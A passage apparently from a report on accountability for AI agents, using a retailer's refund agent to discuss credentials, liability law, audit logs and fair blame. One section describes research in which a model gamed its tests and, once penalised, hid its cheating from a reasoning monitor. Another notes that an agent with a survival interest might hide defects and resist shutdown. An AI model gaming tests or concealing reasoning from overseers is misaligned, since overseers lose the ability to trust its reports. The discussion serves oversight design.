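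Defenders of the evidence standard can reply that people don't fully understand their own decisions either. Šekrst and Geld point to psychological research showing that people's accounts of their motives can differ from what drove their behaviour. A clerk irritated by the customer's tone might sincerely blame the photo. If the law accepts the clerk's reason, it seems unfair to demand a perfect causal history from an agent.

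This reply is partly right. The customer needs a justification, meaning a valid rule and true facts that support the refusal, rather than a map of the model's activations. But a justification is only a pretext if the retailer would have paid another customer on the same facts. With the blurred photo, the agent refused 94 times out of 100 with the note and 21 times without it, so the photo alone doesn't justify refusing this customer. Counterfactual reruns can expose such a pretext more easily in an agent than in a clerk, who can't decide the same case 100 times without remembering earlier attempts.

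The evidence standard is therefore reasonable for deciding whether to run the agent, but each person it refuses should also get a reason that passes this kind of test. If the retailer can't give such a reason for a certain type of refusal, the agent may still approve those requests, but a clerk should make any decision to refuse them.

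## Accountability: who answers for an agent's actions

The customer with the flickering desk lamp may get an honest explanation and still not get her €90 back. If she thinks the refusal is wrong, she needs someone who must answer her objection and someone else who can overrule that answer.

### Accountability as a relation

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

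In the desk lamp case, the actor is the retailer and the forum could be a small-claims court or a consumer ombudsman. The retailer would have to explain the refusal. The forum could ask to see the reruns with and without the "frequent returner" note, and could decide that the retailer broke its own returns policy. A court could order the retailer to pay. Many ombudsmen can't order payment, but Bovens still counts them as forums because their findings can damage a reputation or prompt a more powerful body to act.

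Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. Publishing information isn't enough for accountability either, because no particular forum has to examine it. A retailer that publishes its agent's error rate on its website is being transparent, but nobody has yet held it to account.

Many writers use "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term. Bovens's narrow definition works better for engineers because they can test each part of it, for instance by submitting a complaint and checking whether anyone has to reply.

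The definition also separates accountability from causal responsibility and legal liability. The three can fall on different people, as in the dining table case, where the retailer gave a full refund when it should have sent a €300 tabletop.

| Concept | Question | Answer for the dining table |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What produced the mistake? | The outdated returns policy, the agent's request and the clerk's approval |
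| Accountability | Who must explain it, and to whom? | The head of customer service, to the retailer's board |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | The retailer bears the €1,700 loss unless its contract lets it recover the money from the developer |

The clerk helped cause the loss but could hardly have prevented it. The head of customer service did nothing to cause this refund, but she has to explain it because she is in charge of the agent.

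### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some of a machine's actions, nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
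3. Some of its actions are therefore nobody's responsibility, since the machine itself can't be responsible either.

Even if the refund agent's model learns nothing after release, the second step still partly applies, because the agent chooses how to reach a goal.

Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem in regulation. They cite an argument that it is coherent to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. With agents, one company often has the knowledge and another has the control. The model developer knows how its model tends to fail, while the retailer knows what the agent will be used for. The retailer may never hear of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or doesn't know about it, or because it appears only when someone combines the parts.

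The usual reply is that people can assign duties in advance. A company can accept a duty to correct mistakes it didn't foresee. In many countries, dog owners must pay for a bite they had no reason to expect. The retailer can predict that about 1% of refunds will be wrong, even if it can't tell which ones, and that is enough to set a limit, put money aside and name someone to deal with complaints.

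This reply closes the gap for accountability and for most compensation, but not for blame. If a harm was unforeseeable, it may be right to make the company pay but wrong to condemn the employee named on the form. The law doesn't always follow this reply either. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine often depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence, but a court may struggle to call software negligent.

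### What the retailer has to put in place

| Requirement | At the retailer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The head of customer service answers for the refund agent and can stop it | Five employees, asked separately, give the same name |
| A register | Each agent has an entry with its owner, permissions and model version | A search of the network finds no agent that is missing from the register |
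| A written mandate | One page describes what the agent is for and what it must not do | The enforcement point's rules match the page |
| A verifiable identity | The agent has its own account and cryptographic key | The payment system rejects another program that uses the agent's name |
| A route to a remedy | Every refusal names a contact who can overturn it | Test complaints lead to a decision and, where due, a payment |
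| Incident reporting | A list states which events to report, to whom and how soon | Staff meet the deadlines in a drill with a staged data leak |

#### The owner, the register and the mandate

IMDA advises companies to tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to another agent helps only if the chain of supervision eventually reaches a person. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of the January version, describes the supervisor as a human user or department, which is the safer reading. A department is still a weak owner, because each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. Business managers often use a chart that separates the people who work on a task from the one person with the authority to say yes or no. The agent's owner should be the person with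 that authority, because anyone else could be blamed for the agent's actions without being able to stop them.

IMDA also wants one central system to issue and track all agent identities, so that a company can find unusual agents and remove those it no longer needs. Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents to future research, but they list what it involves: deleting or exporting data, cancelling credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence for audits. If the retailer replaces its agent but forgets to cancel the old payment key, the old agent can still spend money without anyone monitoring it.

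A mandate differs from a set of permissions. The refund agent may have permission to read a customer's old emails because it needs them to handle some complaints, but no mandate to search them for signs of fraud. If it does, the enforcement points may not block the search. The written mandate gives the owner and any later forum a standard for judging the agent's conduct.

#### Remedies and incident reports

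Cranefield and Oren describe four kinds of remedy. For the desk lamp they would be:

- **Redress.** The retailer pays the €90 it should have paid.
- **Compensation.** It covers the costs the customer ran up in pursuing the claim.
- **Sanctions.** It disciplines an employee who ignored warnings about the note, or claims a contractual penalty from the developer.
- **A guarantee against repetition.** It stops showing the agent the note, and reruns the tests to confirm that the note no longer matters.

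Companies tend to stop after the first. But other customers have the same note on their records, and most of them probably never complained. A good remedy includes searching past refusals for those customers and reconsidering their requests.

Companies must also report some mistakes to an authority. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the GDPR generally requires the retailer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, but that duty won't cover the refund agent.

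### Delegated credentials, step by step

To hold someone to account for a payment, the retailer must know which agent requested it and who gave that agent the authority. Suppose the refund agent leaves the €40 payment for the broken lamp, order 1873, to a payment sub-agent. The delegation could work like this:

1. **The retailer grants limited authority.** Its identity service issues the refund agent a digitally signed credential. The agent may act on the retailer's behalf until midnight and refund up to €375 per customer.
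2. **The agent proves its identity.** It holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves its machine, and the credential contains the matching public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
3. **The sub-agent receives a narrower grant.** At the refund agent's request, the identity service issues a second credential for one refund of up to €40, for order 1873, to the original card, within ten minutes. It names the retailer, the refund agent and the sub-agent.
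4. **The payment system checks the chain.** It verifies the signatures, confirms that the sub-agent holds its own private key, and makes sure that nobody has cancelled either grant and that neither has expired. It then checks that the second grant is no wider than the first and that the requested refund fits within both.
5. **The payment system pays and records all three names.**

If *A₁* is the set of actions that the first grant allows, *A₂* the set that the second allows, and so on, the last agent in a chain of *n* grants may do at most

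*A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ*

which means only what every grant allows. If someone mistypes the sub-agent's limit as €4,000, the retailer's €375 limit still applies.

The sub-agent gets its own credential. If it used a copy of the refund agent's, it could do everything the refund agent can, and the records couldn't show which of the two had acted. For a similar reason, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that an agent should act "on behalf of" a user instead of posing as that user. If an agent logs in as a clerk, the records list its refunds under the clerk's name.

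Parts of this system already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can verify they are genuine. They also report that Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials can't be used elsewhere. A signature on its own shows who sent a request, but not what the user authorised.

#### What a valid credential does not prove

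The payment system can confirm every link in the chain and still pay the wrong person. A credential, like the enforcement point, can't show that the lamp was broken. It also can't show that the agent is still following the retailer's instructions, because an attacker who hijacks the agent acts with its real credentials. If the developer has replaced the underlying model since the retailer approved the agent, the credential may no longer describe the agent accurately. Bengio and colleagues therefore want credentials checked again whenever the agent or its model changes.

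IMDA notes that most current identity systems were built for one person with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different ones. Suppose the refund agent works for a clerk who may approve up to €500 and a manager who may approve up to €5,000. If the agent combines their permissions, the clerk can use it to pay out €5,000. The agent should apply the limit of the person it is acting for at that moment, so its credential has to name that person.

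Short-lived agents are another difficulty, because a system may create and delete hundreds of them in an hour. Some agents also keep working after the person who authorised them has logged off. Bengio and colleagues say that companies need a policy on whether those agents' credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. Expiry is the safest default for agents that can make payments.

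### How the frameworks divide the duties

IMDA holds that the deployer and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does. It also asks companies to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what. Its supply chain diagram includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the firms that build the agent system, deployers and end users. Bengio and colleagues assign tasks to these parties in more detail.

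| Party | Main duties according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model against attacks, supply verifiable facts about its origin and abilities, and announce material changes |
| Agent developer | Build the permission checks, logs, approval screens, credentials and stop mechanisms |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments and bind credentials to them |
| Deployer | Set the permissions and approval thresholds, manage credentials, and respond to alerts |

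End users have lighter duties. IMDA wants companies to tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. That makes sense for a clerk who works with the agent every day. But a customer who writes to complain about a lamp has agreed to very little, and the retailer shouldn't be able to shift responsibility for its mistakes onto her with a notice at the bottom of an email.

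IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what the company may use agents for, product teams build and test them, and security teams set the protections. This divides the work sensibly, but the retailer still needs one person or team to answer for the result.

It is less clear how to divide responsibility between companies. Suppose an employee of the retailer uploaded version 12 of the returns policy but didn't delete version 11, and the developer's search software didn't check which was newer. Both companies are partly at fault. Bengio and colleagues often assign shared duties to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. For example, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs should reverse the agent's effects when necessary. This is less helpful when the retailer sets the rules, the developer maintains the software and a cloud company runs the machine, because each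 controls a part of the system.

The model developer should announce "material" changes, but it doesn't know that a slightly different reading of blurred photos would double the retailer's error rate. The retailer's contract should therefore require notice of every model update, access to the suppliers' records after a mistake, and an agreed split of the losses. Companies can also keep suppliers' agents apart. By default, the drug company MSD restricts agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own products. It does this for security, but the restriction should also make it easier to tell whose agent caused a problem.

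### What the law says so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

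The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the refund agent well. A company that uses software to speak on its behalf can't avoid responsibility for a wrong answer by treating the software as a separate party.

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software screened applications for employers. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. The court didn't find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling shows that a supplier can become a defendant alongside its customers.

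In the other case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon because it hadn't authorised the agent, even though its customers had. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's view prevails, even an agent with a perfect delegation chain from its user will also need the website's permission.

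For contracts, Reed and colleagues point to the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. Under the Model Law, the user of an automated system is responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew or should have known that the system was acting in a way the user didn't intend. The retailer would therefore be responsible if its agent sold a €2,000 dining table for €1,800, but not if the agent sold it for €2, because the buyer should have noticed that something was wrong.

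#### New rules in the EU and California

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that fails to hand over relevant evidence also risks a presumption against it, which is a good reason to keep complete logs.

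The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It could apply to an agent that runs a home's heating and lets the pipes freeze. The model developer might also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer couldn't use it to claim a refund that an agent wrongly refused.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault. It included duties to disclose evidence and a presumption that the fault had led to the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national laws, which differ on what the claimant must prove.

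California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. The foreseeability defence still allows them to use much of Matthias's argument, so courts will have to decide how much a company should have expected from an agent that chooses its own steps.

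### Should liability move towards developers?

As agents become more autonomous, their actions depend less on the deployer's instructions and more on the design of the model and the agent. This is the main argument for making developers pay for more of the harm agents cause. Developers also know more about their systems' weaknesses and can correct a fault for every customer at once.

Suppose a flaw in the refund agent costs each of 1,000 retailers €1,700 a year, or €1.7 million in total, and the developer could fix it for €200,000. No single retailer would pay €200,000 to save €1,700 a year. The developer would fix the flaw if it had to bear the losses, but may not if its customers bear them.

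One argument against making the developer pay for all wrong refunds is that the retailer, as deployer, decides what the agent may do and who checks it. If the developer had to pay, the retailer could cancel the clerk's reviews of large refunds, save €300 a month and leave the developer with another €1,600 to pay. The retailer also partly decides how autonomous the agent is, since it can require approval for every payment. Developers facing unlimited claims might refuse to sell to small firms or charge them far more. Insurance could spread the cost, but Bengio and colleagues say that methods for pricing agent failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage.

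Reed and colleagues propose that the user, here the retailer, stay primarily responsible, while regulators also place duties on suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This suits suppliers such as Microsoft, which funded the paper, because the retailer answers before they do. It is still the best of the options for the people an agent harms, provided the retailer must compensate them in full and then recovers the suppliers' share. A customer with a broken lamp can't be expected to work out which of four companies misread her photo.

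The retailer's claim against its suppliers is the weak point, because a small retailer may have signed a standard contract that excludes nearly all of the developer's liability. Moving some liability to developers by law makes most sense in such cases, for defects that the deployer could neither see nor fix.

### Can an agent account for its own conduct?

Cranefield and Oren propose designing agents that take part in accounting for their own actions. Such an agent would choose plans it could later defend, decide what to record while it works, and answer questions afterwards. The process would have three phases: the agent gives its account, the person or agent in charge questions it, and a judgement follows, with a remedy if necessary.

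In a hypothetical example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake, and one arrives hours late because its map was missing an obstacle. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new mapping flight. The robot replies that its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and orders more mapping flights, which delays maintenance. Days later several drones fail, and the operator has to explain to a supervisor why nobody consulted a technician.

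The example shows why asking questions is often more useful than reading a log, which would show the delay but not the bad rule behind it. But these robots follow explicit rules and report them accurately, whereas a language model might sincerely cite the blurred photo and leave out the note.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that an agent has nothing to lose. A human operator who considers hiding a problem knows that doing so could end their career. An AI system may predict that someone will discover the problem, but it has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, which may improve the next version but doesn't deter this one. Giving agents a strong interest in their own survival might deter them somewhat, but it would also give them a reason to hide defects and resist shutdown.

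Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. This holds only if the agent's goals give it a reason to avoid sanctions, which is a large assumption for language models.

The two papers are compatible if one separates the parts of Bovens's definition. An agent can be built to explain itself and answer questions, and this is worth doing because it helps people find faults. But it can't yet face consequences in the way that makes a person careful, so it can't take the owner's place. Its account is best treated like that of a witness who may be mistaken. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and audit it, and the same precaution makes sense for explanations. The refund agent can draft the retailer's reply to the ombudsman, but the head of customer service should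 check the draft against the trace and the reruns before she signs it.

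## Where the principles conflict

The retailer needs the customer's email, her photo and the note on her record to answer an ombudsman about the refused desk lamp. Under the GDPR, she can ask the retailer to erase personal data it no longer needs. The retailer can't defend or correct its decision if it deletes everything, but keeping everything breaks data protection law.

Better engineering removes most of the tension in some of these conflicts, because one design can meet both requirements. This is true of the conflicts between full logs and erasure, between strict control and availability, and between light controls and good evidence. Engineering helps much less with conflicts over a model's reasoning, secrets and blame. These remain under every known design, so someone has to decide who loses out.

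### Full logs and the right to erasure

A hash chain exposes any change to an old entry. If the retailer deletes a customer's name from an entry, the chain no longer verifies, and an honest erasure looks like tampering. The solution is to keep personal data outside the chain:

1. The logging service creates a random key for each refund case and uses it to encrypt the emails, photos and model inputs.
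2. It stores the encrypted file separately. The chain entry contains the time, the amount, the rule, the decision and a hash of the encrypted file.
3. When a customer has a right to erasure, the retailer destroys every copy of the key, deletes the file and adds an entry recording the erasure.
4. An auditor can still verify the chain, because no old entry has changed.

The toy hash function from the earlier dining table example shows why this works. Suppose the file contains only the customer's number, 41, and the key is 83. Adding them and taking the remainder after division by 97 gives 27, which goes into the chain. If the previous hash is 76, the next is the remainder of (7 × 76 + 27) ÷ 97, which is 74. After the retailer destroys the key, an auditor can still compute 74 from 76 and 27, but the 27 could stand for any customer number from 0 to 96.

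Hashing the plain number would not have protected the customer. The chain would then contain 88, and anyone could try all 97 customer numbers and find that only 41 hashes to 88. Real hash functions have the same weakness when there are few possible inputs, since a computer can try a million customer numbers in about a second.

Two recent agent designs use similar methods. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers decisions and digests of the content, so the operator can later clear the encrypted content and record the clearing in the chain. A buyer should ask whether the digests use a secret key, because without one, someone could work out the content by guessing. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values in tool calls with hash commitments, so a company can prove a value later without storing such values in bulk in the log.

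Poor key management can undo all of this. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, software derives each event's key from one key for a whole period. Deleting the event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the period key can derive it again. The operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the period key. If destroying it would also make other customers' records unreadable, it must first re-encrypt the records it wants to keep. Using a separate random key for each case avoids this, but leaves the retailer with thousands of keys to manage. Backups and cloud services may also hold copies of the keys. NIST (2025) expanded its guidance on erasure by key destruction to cover when it may be acceptable for an outside party to manage the keys.

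#### What regulators accept

The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) became final on 7 July. They only partly cover blockchains that one organisation runs for itself, as the retailer does, but the EDPB considers the guidelines' protective measures potentially useful for any blockchain that handles personal data.

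The guidelines give the technique qualified support. Deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, unless the key has leaked or someone breaks the encryption. But encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a keyed hash of it. The EDPB therefore advises organisations to keep the data itself off the blockchain, even when it is encrypted. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase data.

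Some respondents to the EDPB's consultation asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but it did not (EDPB, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* calls this a missed opportunity to explain when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The EDPB's caution has some basis, as a coordinated check of how 764 organisations handle erasure requests found that some relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data (EDPB, 2026).

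The remaining entries can also identify someone. A person with access to the payment records may be able to tell who received a refund of €2,000 at 14:02 on a known date. Once the key is gone, an auditor can prove that the agent refused a request but not whether the photo showed a fault. The GDPR lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, so a fraudster can't simply erase the evidence. But in ordinary cases erasure still destroys evidence, even with better cryptography.

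### Strict control and availability

An enforcement point can break down like any other program. If it fails closed, the payment system rejects every refund until someone repairs it, and if it fails open, refunds go out unchecked.

Oswal and Cadeddu defend failing closed, because a control that fails open offers guarantees only while nothing is wrong. They admit that the enforcement point must then be reliable enough for the most critical agent that depends on it.

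For refunds, failing closed is the better choice on these figures. It would delay about 28 refunds during a two-hour outage. If the enforcement point failed open, the daily cap would be down too, so an agent stuck paying €40 every second could pay out €288,000 in the same time. Failing open would also give an attacker a good reason to crash the enforcement point.

Other actions need the opposite setting. An agent that closes a valve when it detects a gas leak shouldn't have to wait for a server to come back. The designer should therefore decide for each action whether taking it wrongly or failing to take it would do more harm.

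The retailer can also compromise. While the enforcement point is working, it can reserve €800 of the daily cap and give the payment system a signed permit for 20 refunds of up to €40 each. The payment system honours the permit during an outage, and 20 refunds last nearly an hour and a half at the usual rate. The retailer can lose at most €800. The permit has to expire quickly, though, because notice that someone has stopped the agent may not reach the payment system during the outage.

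A second enforcement point also helps. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about four minutes a month. But a faulty rule update could disable both at once. If they lose contact, neither can track the other's payments, and together they could pay out €40,000 in a day. Giving each a cap of €10,000 prevents this, though one may then refuse valid refunds while the other is still under its cap.

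Logging raises the same problem. If software must sign each record before it releases the action, actions queue up. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster method that saves the record first and signs it shortly afterwards. Until the record is signed, a change to it would go undetected, so they advise companies to treat the delay as a security decision as well as a matter of speed.

### Light controls and missing evidence

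Keeping fewer records for low-risk agents saves money, but the missing records may be the only way to discover that an agent isn't low-risk. Suppose the retailer keeps full traces for a random 1% of small refund requests, and each month the agent wrongly refuses 20 of these requests from customers with foreign names. The chance that a month's sample includes none of those refusals is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even if the sample includes one, a single refusal isn't enough to reveal a pattern.

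Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell a heavier alternative, accept that simple checks inside the agent's own program are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions and deals with no outside parties, and if no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. This is sensible, but the last condition is a prediction. A company may find out that it was wrong only when someone sues and it has no records of what the agent did.

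The best response is to keep a short entry for every decision in every tier and vary only the depth of the controls and the full traces. The retailer's entries are so small that omitting them would save almost no space. The retailer can also keep all full traces for a few months, then delete those nobody needs.

Refused actions provide another warning that requires little data. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any undefined action and keeps one row for each type of attempt, recording the parameters' names but never their values. If the refund agent tries to change a customer's bank details, the row shows that the agent may be in the wrong tier, but it doesn't contain the bank details. Using one row per type also prevents an agent that keeps retrying from filling the table.

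The absence of warnings doesn't prove that a system is safe. The same developers found that one of their verifiers had checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The retailer should therefore occasionally stage an attempt at a forbidden action to test whether anyone notices.

The EU AI Act deals with part of this problem. A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before release, so a regulator can check it. But the document describes only how the provider expects the system to behave, so the regulator still needs later records to see what it does.

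Even with good records, the retailer would need data on people's origins to find out whether the agent treats people of different origins equally, and the GDPR protects such data especially strictly. Names are a poor substitute for this data. Better auditing therefore requires more intrusion into people's privacy, which the retailer has to justify.

### Readable reasoning and truthful reasoning

People who oversee an agent want reasoning they can read, and a developer might train the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. This training can teach the model to leave out its real reasons.

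In the best-known experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests (Baker, Huizinga et al., *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit before the tests could fail, and it often wrote out its plan in its reasoning. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read that reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

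The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. At first this reduced the cheating somewhat. With further training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor missed most of it.

For example, suppose the model gains 1 point if the tests pass and loses 1 point if the monitor flags its reasoning.

| What the model does | Tests pass | Monitor flags it | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
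|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Open and silent cheating earn the same reward without the penalty, so training doesn't favor silent cheating. With the penalty, silent cheating earns three times as much reward as honest work.

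OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought away from graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, so that they score only the model's output. A developer that wants polished text for users can have the model write a separate summary and leave the original reasoning for monitors.

The retailer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the developer asks clerks to rate the refund agent's reasoning and trains the model on their ratings. Clerks would probably mark down reasoning that mentions the "frequent returner" note, because the policy doesn't allow it. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the note even though it still influences the decision, so clerks should rate the decision instead.

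This practice doesn't remove all the pressure. The same model writes both the answer and the reasoning, so habits it learns in one may carry over to the other. A developer that repeatedly discards model versions whose reasoning triggers the monitor may select for versions that hide their reasons. Reasoning can also become less useful by getting shorter, as with GPT-6 Astra. A deployer also can't check what a model developer's graders saw.

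Developers can use the monitor's findings to watch the model or to train it, but the more they train the model on those findings, the less they can rely on them to watch it.

### Disclosure, security and trade secrets

Both refused customers and fraudsters want to know the retailer's rules. If the retailer announces that it reviews only refunds above €375, fraudsters will request amounts just below that.

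Security engineers try to build systems that remain safe even when an attacker knows how they work. The retailer's running total for each customer meets this standard, because someone who knows the threshold must still keep each account below €375 a month to avoid a review. The retailer can therefore publish the rule without much risk.

An organisation can't disclose the signs it uses to recognise fake photos, because fraudsters would learn to avoid them. Suppliers also withhold information for commercial reasons, and Reed and colleagues point out that this includes what suppliers know about risks.

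The practical answer is to give different people different information, through what Dykstra calls "role-specific accountability views". The customer gets the rule and the facts that decided her case, the auditor also gets the thresholds and traces, and the security team gets the known methods of attack. The EU's highest court applied a similar idea to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

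The customer still has to trust an authority that has seen information she can't see, and few people will go to court over a €90 lamp. Suppliers therefore risk little by calling ordinary information a trade secret.

Deciding whether to publish an agent's weaknesses is harder still. With ordinary software, researchers usually tell the developer first and publish once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. But prompt injection has no complete fix. Publishing a successful attack helps attackers, while keeping it secret leaves deployers unable to judge their risk. Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the harm in both cases, but somebody still has to decide whether to publish.

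### Human control and fair blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system over which they had limited control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the damage, which protects the technology and its maker.

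One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that automation had also eroded the skills they needed.

A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she could have braked, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

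Dykstra explains that blame tends to shift to the nearest person because people who sign something off have professional and legal duties by default, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for it. If an agent and a clerk both approve a refund, only the clerk's name is on the record.

Suppose the retailer makes one clerk approve all 10,000 refunds a month. Working 140 hours a month, the clerk has about 50 seconds for each. The retailer can now claim that a human checks every refund, and can blame the clerk when one goes wrong. It may also hope to escape the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, warns against such arrangements. Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which is not official policy, says human involvement in significant decisions must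 not be "tokenistic" and must allow real intervention.

A fair rule would hold a reviewer responsible only if she had the relevant information, enough time, the authority to refuse and a realistic chance of noticing the problem. Otherwise, the person who designed the job should answer for the mistake. To apply this rule, the retailer needs a record of what the screen showed, how long the request was open and how many other requests were waiting. The clerk who approved the €2,000 dining table would not be held responsible, because the record would show that her screen displayed the outdated policy.

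The record that protects clerks from unfair blame also reduces their privacy, because the retailer can use it to monitor them from minute to minute. Moving responsibility up to a manager also has limits, because the head of customer service can change the clerk's workload but not the model. Reed and colleagues quote a review for the UK's financial regulator that predicts a gap between what AI systems decide and what any responsible individual can meaningfully control.

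### What the frameworks say about trade-offs

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines contain the clearest procedure for handling these conflicts. Developers and deployers should identify the conflicting interests, acknowledge the trade-off openly and assess the risk to fundamental rights. The decision must be reasoned and documented, the person who makes it must be accountable, and someone must keep reviewing it. If no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. The group also holds that some rights, such as human dignity, must never be traded off.

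NIST's AI Risk Management Framework likewise states that its goals can conflict and calls for the resulting decisions to be transparent and justifiable. It leaves each organisation to make the choice according to its context.

The EDPB is stricter about data protection principles, which it describes as "not negotiable", although how an organisation applies them may vary with context and risk. A company may therefore choose how to erase a customer's data, but it may not override the customer's right to erasure just to keep its audit trail tidy.

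Other documents contain conflicting requirements without explaining how to reconcile them. The DRCF lists both traceable logs and data minimisation among the requirements of the UK's data protection regulator. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025), a think tank with more than 85 member companies, treats logging large volumes of data after a task as a privacy risk. The same report, also titled *Agentic AI*, also recommends logging an agent's decisions, inputs and outputs. The think tank wants regulators to interpret data minimisation flexibly, which would suit its members.

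None of these documents ranks the five principles or sets thresholds for choosing between them. They also barely address decision-makers who benefit from the choice, such as a retailer that saves money by keeping fewer records of its refusals. Requiring the company to document its choice is a modest remedy, since a bad decision can be thoroughly documented, but it forces the company to record who loses and gives later auditors a record they can challenge.

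### One decision from start to finish: the refund agent's logs

The retailer's head of customer service now has to decide what information to keep about each refund request, with advice from the data protection officer and the engineer who maintains the logs.

The retailer first establishes that it needs the logs to settle disputes with customers, find faults in the agent and let an auditor check payments. It rules out using them for advertising or for training the model. The marketing team would like the emails, but none of the three purposes requires sharing them.

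The retailer keeps records for three years. EU law makes sellers liable for most defects that appear within two years of delivery, and the third year covers disputes that start late, though the right period depends on national law. Refusals need fuller records than small payments, because a customer who got her €40 back rarely complains.

| Data | How the retailer stores it | Who may read it | How long |
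|---|---|---|---|
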